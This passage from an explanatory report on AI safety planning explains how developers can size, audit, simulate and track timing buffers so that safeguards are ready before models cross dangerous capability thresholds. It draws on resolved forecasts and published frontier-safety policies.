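Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no fixed buffer either. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months with its evidence about its models, its safeguards and its assessment of the remaining risk. It publishes an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic calls for developers to make strong arguments that the risks are contained, and it avoids detailed lists of tests or controls, which it came to consider too rigid.

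This approach removes a number that the company couldn't measure. But a written argument can contain several cautious assumptions, or none, and outsiders can't add them up unless the developer states their sizes in the same units. The policy doesn't prevent a Risk Report from listing each cautious assumption with its size in months.

An argument can also include choices that make it less cautious. One of the two tests in version 3.4's threshold for automated research requires the pace of progress to double relative to both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. Using both baselines can make the alarm later than using only one.

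### An audit procedure

A planner can usually find duplicated caution by working backwards from the start date.

1. List every assumption that affects the date, the build time or the buffer, with the name of the person who chose it.
2. Ask that person for the value they would use if being early and being late were equally bad. Replace the assumption with this central estimate and record the change in months.
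3. Decide what each change was protecting against. If a margin in the pool already covers that error, leave the central estimate in place. If the change corrects a measured bias, restore it. If it covers a risk that no margin includes, add a new margin.
4. Pool the margins at one confidence level, allow for correlation, and write down the level.

Suppose the planner in the running example receives a different plan, with a crossing in 5 months, a build time of 5 months and a buffer of 10.5 months. On these figures, work should have started 10.5 months ago. The planner traces four assumptions.

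| Assumption | Effect on the start date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest credible trend | 6 months earlier | Reverse it, because the pool already includes model error |
| Correction for a test that understates the model | 1 month earlier | Keep it as a measured bias |
| Build time of 5 months instead of 4 | 1 month earlier | Use 4, and pool the extra month as a 95% margin |
| Factor of 1.5 on the buffer | 3.5 months earlier | Remove it, because nobody can say what it covers |

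The crossing is now 11 months away, the build takes 4 months and the buffer is √(3² + 2² + 6² + 1²) = 7.1 months, so work should start today. More than 10 months of apparent delay came from caution that was already in the plan or that nobody could explain.

If the developer has evidence that its teams set their margins too narrow, as machine operators tend to, the factor of 1.5 is justified and should stay. The buffer is then 10.6 months, and work should have started 3.6 months ago.

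The second step needs the most care, because people often mistake a cautious figure for a central one. The Safety Case Forum describes a nuclear operator whose worst-case figure for radiation doses inside the body was about 200 times its best estimate. When the operator reviewed the best estimate, it found many cautious assumptions and decided that the estimate was already cautious enough to use as the safe figure. A forecaster may likewise have to check whether someone chose the "central" trend's starting date or data because they gave an earlier crossing.

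Planners also make cautious assumptions for convenience, such as using the fastest-moving domain's doubling time for every threshold. This does no harm while the start dates leave plenty of time. The Safety Case Forum warns that such assumptions are hard to find later, when they start to matter, so planners should label each one as they make it.

The planner should look as hard for optimism as for excess caution. Finkel describes a study of arsenic from a smelter in Tacoma, in which the EPA cut its estimate of emissions from the main stacks to about a quarter of the earlier figure. The EPA also found that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by a factor of about two. The leaks were closer to the ground, where people breathe, so the two changes roughly balanced. Auditing only the stacks would have made the original estimate look far too high.

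### Layers worth keeping

Some caution protects against errors that nobody has listed. Finkel compares it to the safety margins engineers add for failures they haven't identified. Risk assessors had left out several effects that were hard to quantify, including the chemicals people inhale while showering and the large differences in how easily people develop cancer. Both omissions made the risk estimates too low for at least some people, and cautious inputs elsewhere may have made up for them.

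Removing caution piece by piece can therefore go too far. According to Finkel's shorter article, the EPA lowered its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 9. Government researchers who analysed the uncertainty as a whole found that a 95th-percentile estimate might have needed to be 1.5 times higher than the original. If they were right, the new figure was about 13 times too low to be a 95th-percentile estimate.

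A forecaster can allow for unlisted errors openly by giving them a separate margin. The planner pools this margin with the others if those errors are equally likely to make crossings earlier or later, and adds it in full if they mostly make crossings earlier. Past omissions in AI forecasts have caused errors in both directions, so they don't settle whether to pool the margin or add it.

A buffer that counts caution twice can also be about right by accident. If each pair of the three errors has a correlation of 0.5 and every team has reported only two thirds of its true margin, the running example needs a buffer of 1.5 × 9.2 = 13.8 months. The planner who kept the fast date and added the full pool has 13 months. A developer should therefore check for correlation and overconfidence before it shortens a plan to remove double counting.

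The other argument for hidden layers is that managers are less likely to remove them. When a launch is running late, a manager can cut a 7-month buffer on a chart to 5 months in one meeting, but few managers will ask for a different trend line or a higher pass mark.

Hidden caution can also run out without anyone noticing. The Safety Case Forum has seen teams use the same cautious assumption to answer one unexpected problem after another until they had used it up. If a forecast assumes a fast trend that adds 6 months of caution, a team may cite it to excuse a test that is 2 months late, a build that is 2 months longer and a weaker testing effort that hides 3 months of progress. Each excuse sounds acceptable, but together they use 7 months, 1 more than the trend provides.

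When a manager cuts a visible buffer from 7 months to 5, the planner can reply that coverage, the chance that the safeguard is ready in time, falls from 95% to 88%. No one can make that calculation for caution that isn't written down. A better protection against trimming is a rule that only someone outside the launch team can shorten the buffer, and only by stating the new coverage in writing. A developer that can't enforce such a rule has a reason to keep one cautious assumption in the forecast, but it should choose the assumption deliberately and tell the person who sets the buffer how many months it is worth.

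## Checking the total and revising it

An audit can remove duplicated caution but can't show whether the remaining buffer is the right size. A developer can check the total buffer by simulating the forecast many times and comparing past forecasts with what happened. After the work starts, the developer can use each new test result to check whether the buffer is still long enough.

### Simulating the crossing date

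The pooling formula reduces each error to its margin and treats the total as a plain sum. In a simulation, often called a Monte Carlo method, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain term, calculates the crossing date, and repeats the process thousands of times. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Draw the number of doublings left from a bell curve centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 0.46. This is the evaluation noise.
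2. Draw the doubling time from a bell curve centred on 4 months, with a standard deviation of 0.41. This is the input uncertainty.
3. Draw the model error, in months, from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.65.
4. Multiply the first two numbers and add the third to get a crossing date.
5. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the dates from earliest to latest.
6. Find the date that has 5% of the results before it. The buffer is the time between that date and the central forecast.

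That date is about 5 months away, so the buffer is 7.0 months, the same as from pooling. If the errors are correlated, the simulation has to draw them from a joint distribution. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the simulated buffer is about 9.0 months, compared with 9.2 from the general formula.

The buffer typically varies by about 0.3 months from one simulation to the next with 1,000 draws, and by about 0.03 months with 100,000.

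The standard guidance on such simulations is JCGM (2008), a supplement to the international guide on measurement uncertainty. It divides the work into formulation, propagation and summarising. During formulation, the analyst chooses the model and assigns a distribution to each input, or a joint distribution to inputs that aren't independent. All the judgement goes into this stage, because the other two need no further knowledge of the subject.

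Any wrong assumption about dependence therefore carries over into a simulation's result. If the true correlations are 0.5 and the planner draws the errors independently, the simulation gives 7.0 months however many draws it uses, and the real coverage is 89%. Tenera, who sized project buffers by simulation, warned that the results are questionable if the estimates behind them are inaccurate. Tenera tested the buffers by simulating the same projects, so the test couldn't reveal a wrong estimate.

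Planners also need to check which interval their software reports. JCGM gives an example of a lopsided distribution whose shortest 95% interval leaves out 0.6% of cases at the low end and 4.4% at the high end. If the low end were the early side of a forecast, a buffer built from it would give 99.4% coverage instead of 95%.

### When simulation and formula disagree

The two methods agree when the total is a weighted sum of the errors and every error follows a bell curve. They can differ when uncertain terms multiply each other, when the result is lopsided, or when one source that doesn't follow a bell curve dominates the total.

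The running example multiplies two uncertain terms, but both errors are so small that multiplying them has an effect of less than 0.1 months. The effect is larger if model error changes the pace instead of shifting the date. At their 95% levels, model error halves the 12-month wait, which is equivalent to doubling the pace, and input uncertainty multiplies the pace by 1.2. If the planner draws both as lognormal multipliers of the pace, the buffer is about 6.5 months at 95% confidence and 8.0 at 99%, compared with 7.0 and 9.9 from pooling.

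The simulated buffers are shorter because a faster pace can shorten the wait but can't make it negative, whereas a bell curve in months gives about a 1-in-400 chance that the crossing has already happened. It could have already happened if the error is in the link between the test and the danger, since the true threshold could be lower than the developer assumed. The shorter buffer is therefore justified only for errors in the trend.

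The crossing dates in the same draws also spread further late than early. The earliest 5% come at least 6.5 months early, while the latest 5% come more than 13 months late. Multiplying the standard deviation of all the dates by 1.645 would give a buffer of 10.6 months, which is too long because the late crossings inflate the standard deviation. The planner should instead read the buffer directly from the early end of the sorted dates.

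When one source of error dominates, pooling can give a buffer that is too long or too short. Suppose the only possible model error is that the main trend is wrong and a fast trend brings the crossing forward by 6 months. The 95% margin for model error is 6 months whether the fast trend has a 6% or a 20% chance, so pooling gives 7 months in both cases. The simulated buffer is 5.1 months with a 6% chance and 7.5 months with a 20% chance.

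If the two methods differ by more than about half a month, the planner should find the assumption responsible before choosing between them.

### Forecasts that have resolved

Both the simulation and the formula depend on the developer's estimate of how large its errors are, and only outcomes can test that estimate. Few forecasts of dangerous capabilities have resolved, but several surveys from 2022 onwards are close substitutes.

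The forecast closest to a real threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, about five years early.

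The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes an earlier tournament, which collected forecasts in 2022. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. A developer that took a 95% buffer from the superforecasters' distribution would have started too late, while one that used the experts' distribution would have started just in time. Across this and three other AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

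**Results for 2025.** In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column of the table gives each difference in months, on the rough assumption that scores rose steadily through the year.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Timing |
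|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | about 5 months early |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | about 3 months early |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | on time |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | on time |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 3 to 9 months late |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is 3 months late if the starting point is the 55% score that forecasters first saw, and 9 months late if it is o3's 72%, which arrived while the survey was open.

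The same people gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high by the end of 2025, which it did. OpenAI also raised its levels for cybersecurity and model autonomy from low to medium. The median forecaster had given those increases chances of 60% and 65%. Only the rise to high came earlier than the median forecaster expected, and a 95% buffer based on the 30% forecast would have covered it.

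Forecasters who expected fast progress have often predicted events too early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks a detailed scenario the group published in April 2025 and finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event forecast to be 12 months away would take about 18.

Forecasters also expected AI to give novices more practical help than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that, before a trial with 153 novices, 77 forecasters predicted the share who would complete three core laboratory tasks for reconstructing a virus. The median forecast for novices with AI models was 27%, but only 5.2% of them succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet.

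AI passed the virology test years earlier than forecast, but it helped people in a real laboratory less than expected, at least with models from mid-2025. The gap between these results is the error in linking a measure to a threshold, which is part of model error. A developer has to state whether its forecast is about a test score, its own declaration that a model has crossed the threshold, or a measured effect on people.

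The record supports extrapolating a trend as the central forecast, but it doesn't justify moving every forecast in one direction. Across the 38 questions that had resolved in the 2022 tournament, most of them not about AI, neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat a simple extrapolation.

### How little a short record proves

A developer can check whether its buffers have the planned coverage by counting how many crossings came earlier than the buffers allowed, but a short record without misses is weak evidence. A buffer with 85% coverage has a 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, chance of having no misses in ten independent forecasts.

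| True coverage | Chance of no miss in 10 forecasts | Clean results needed to rule it out at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 85% | 20% | 19 |
| 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 95% | 60% | 59 |

The last column gives the smallest number of forecasts for which a clean record would have less than a 5% chance at a given coverage. A developer would need 19 clean results in a row to rule out 85% coverage, but a buffer with true 95% coverage would fail that test 62% of the time.

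One miss doesn't prove much either. A buffer with 95% coverage has a 40% chance of at least one miss in ten forecasts. Two or more misses are stronger evidence that the buffer is too small, because the chance of that is 9% if the coverage is 95% and 46% if it is 85%.

These figures apply only if the forecasts are independent. If a developer forecasts ten thresholds from one trend line and the errors always move together, an 85% buffer will produce no misses 85% of the time, because the forecasts will all hold or all miss.

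Records also grow slowly. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few organisations publish a longer record, and a developer with three or four thresholds could take decades to reach 19 crossings.

The size and direction of the errors are more informative than a count of misses. Suppose three crossings came 4, 5 and 6 months early. The 7-month buffer covered them all, so there were no misses. But if the forecasts were unbiased and their errors had the example's standard deviation of 4.26 months, three independent crossings would average 5 or more months early only about 2% of the time. The developer should suspect a bias and correct its next forecast.

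A developer can also forecast its next few test results, with a 95% limit for each, and check those forecasts. They resolve within months, so the record grows faster, though several results from one model provide less evidence than the same number from different models. The accuracy of these forecasts shows whether the margins for noise and inputs are about right, but provides little evidence about the link between the test and the danger.

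### Tracking the buffer

Project managers track how much of a buffer has been used and act at set points. *Multi-project buffer setting and dynamic monitoring of a critical chain* (Meng and Bu, 2025) describes the usual scheme. Managers do nothing while a project has used less than a third of its buffer (the green zone). Between one third and two thirds (yellow), they look for the cause and take countermeasures. Beyond two thirds (red), they act at once, for example by speeding up the work or reducing its scope.

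The equivalent for a capability forecast is to compare each new test result with the forecast path. In the running example, the time horizon should grow from 320 minutes to 640 after 4 months, 1,280 after 8 and 2,560 after 12. A model that is one doubling ahead of this path has used up 4 months of buffer. The yellow zone of a 7-month buffer begins at 0.58 doublings ahead, and the red zone at 1.17.

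Meng and Bu note that fixed trigger points cause false warnings because projects naturally use more of the buffer as they progress. In forecasts, false warnings occur instead because the path starts from one noisy test result and is compared with another. If the two errors are independent, a model exactly on the path will appear to be in the yellow zone about 15% of the time and in the red zone about 3.5%. The first response to a yellow result should therefore be a second test with new tasks.

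The second response is to recompute the buffer. Suppose the work started after 1 month, as planned, so the safeguards will be ready after 5 months. After 3 months, the predicted horizon is 538 minutes, but the newest model reaches 1,076, which is one doubling ahead. The remaining 1.25 doublings take 4 months each, so the crossing is now expected at month 8. That leaves 3 of the original 7 months of buffer, which is in the yellow zone.

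The developer also has to recalculate how much buffer it needs. The margin for evaluation noise stays at 3 months, while the margin for inputs shrinks to 0.8 months as the remaining distance shrinks. The margin for model error falls to 2.5 months if the error comes entirely from the trend, but stays at 6 if it comes from the link between the test and the danger. The buffer needed is therefore between 4.0 and 6.8 months, so the developer's remaining 3 months are at least a month short.

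The result might also mean that progress has sped up. The AI Futures Project revises its scenario by estimating how fast actual progress is relative to the forecast and adjusting later dates to match. In the example, the model gained 1.75 doublings in 3 months instead of 0.75, which is 2.3 times the forecast pace. At that pace, the remaining 1.25 doublings would take about 2 months, and the crossing would come just as the safeguards are finished. The developer can't tell from one result whether the gap is a single jump or a faster trend, so until a second result arrives it should prepare for the earlier date, for example by delaying the next training run or putting more staff on the safeguards.

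A result behind the path adds months back to the buffer, as an early finish does in a project. The developer should confirm it with a second test before relaxing, as it would confirm a result ahead of the path.

### Refilling the buffer on paper

A team under pressure can also get months back by changing its assumptions. In the example, raising the doubling time from 4 months to 5 moves the crossing from month 8 to month 9.25 and adds 1.25 months to the buffer, although no model has changed.

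The planner can show this by also applying the new assumption to the original forecast. With a doubling time of 5 months, the first forecast would have been 15 months rather than 12, so the crossing has since moved forward by 5.75 months rather than 4. The test result is more surprising under the slower trend, so it is evidence against that trend.

Selective retesting has a similar effect. If a team repeats only the tests with alarming results and keeps the lower of the two scores, it understates the capabilities of the retested models by about a quarter of a doubling on average, or 1 month. The team should average the two scores instead.

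Some changes of assumption are justified, and a developer needs a way to make them openly. The AI Futures Project's revision is a good model. Its scenario put the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Adjusting for observed progress, which was 65% of the forecast pace, moved that to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Adding expected slowdowns in the growth of computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Because the group gives both ranges, a reader can see how much of the delay comes from evidence and how much from a new assumption.

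The same review shows why a developer should keep a dated copy of its forecast. The group had published a time-horizon curve that contained an error. Progress was at 0.66 times the pace of that curve but 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the underlying model, so whether the forecast looks badly wrong or almost exactly right depends on which version is the benchmark. A developer should keep the old figure on record even when the adjustment is legitimate, as with Google DeepMind's option to move its alert thresholds.

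### The record a reviewer needs

JCGM's list of what to report with a measurement includes the estimate, its standard uncertainty, the coverage probability and the ends of the interval. A reviewer of a timing buffer also needs to see its components. The table shows a completed record for the running example, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of errors and 1 month of bias.

| Entry | Value | Evidence or reason |
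|---|---|---|
| Forecast path | 320 minutes now, doubling every 4 months, crossing in 12 months | latest test, fitted trend, date of the forecast |
| Evaluation noise | 3 months at 95% | confidence interval of the latest test |
| Input uncertainty | 2 months at 95% | spending plan and chip orders |
| Model error | 6 months at 95% | fastest credible trend is 4.2 months earlier, with a 1-in-8 chance (judgement) |
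| Correlations | 0.3 for every pair | default from cost estimating, no data of its own |
| Bias | 1 month, added in full | tests used last year's tools |
| Rule | pooling with correlation, plus bias | the errors share causes |
| Buffer | 8.4 + 1 = 9.4 months | simulation gives 8.2 before bias |
| Build time | 4 months | safeguards team's central estimate |
| Start date | 1.4 months ago | 12 − 4 − 9.4 |

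The record should also list every later change, with the old and new values, the reason and who approved it. Signatories to the EU Code could attach the record to their case that a safety margin is "appropriate" under Measure 4.1.

With these entries, a reviewer can recalculate the buffer by hand and see how much each disagreement changes it. Raising the correlations to 0.5 adds 0.8 months. Changing the chance of the fastest trend from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4 raises the margin for model error to about 10 months and adds nearly 4 months to the buffer, so a reviewer with limited time should question that probability first.
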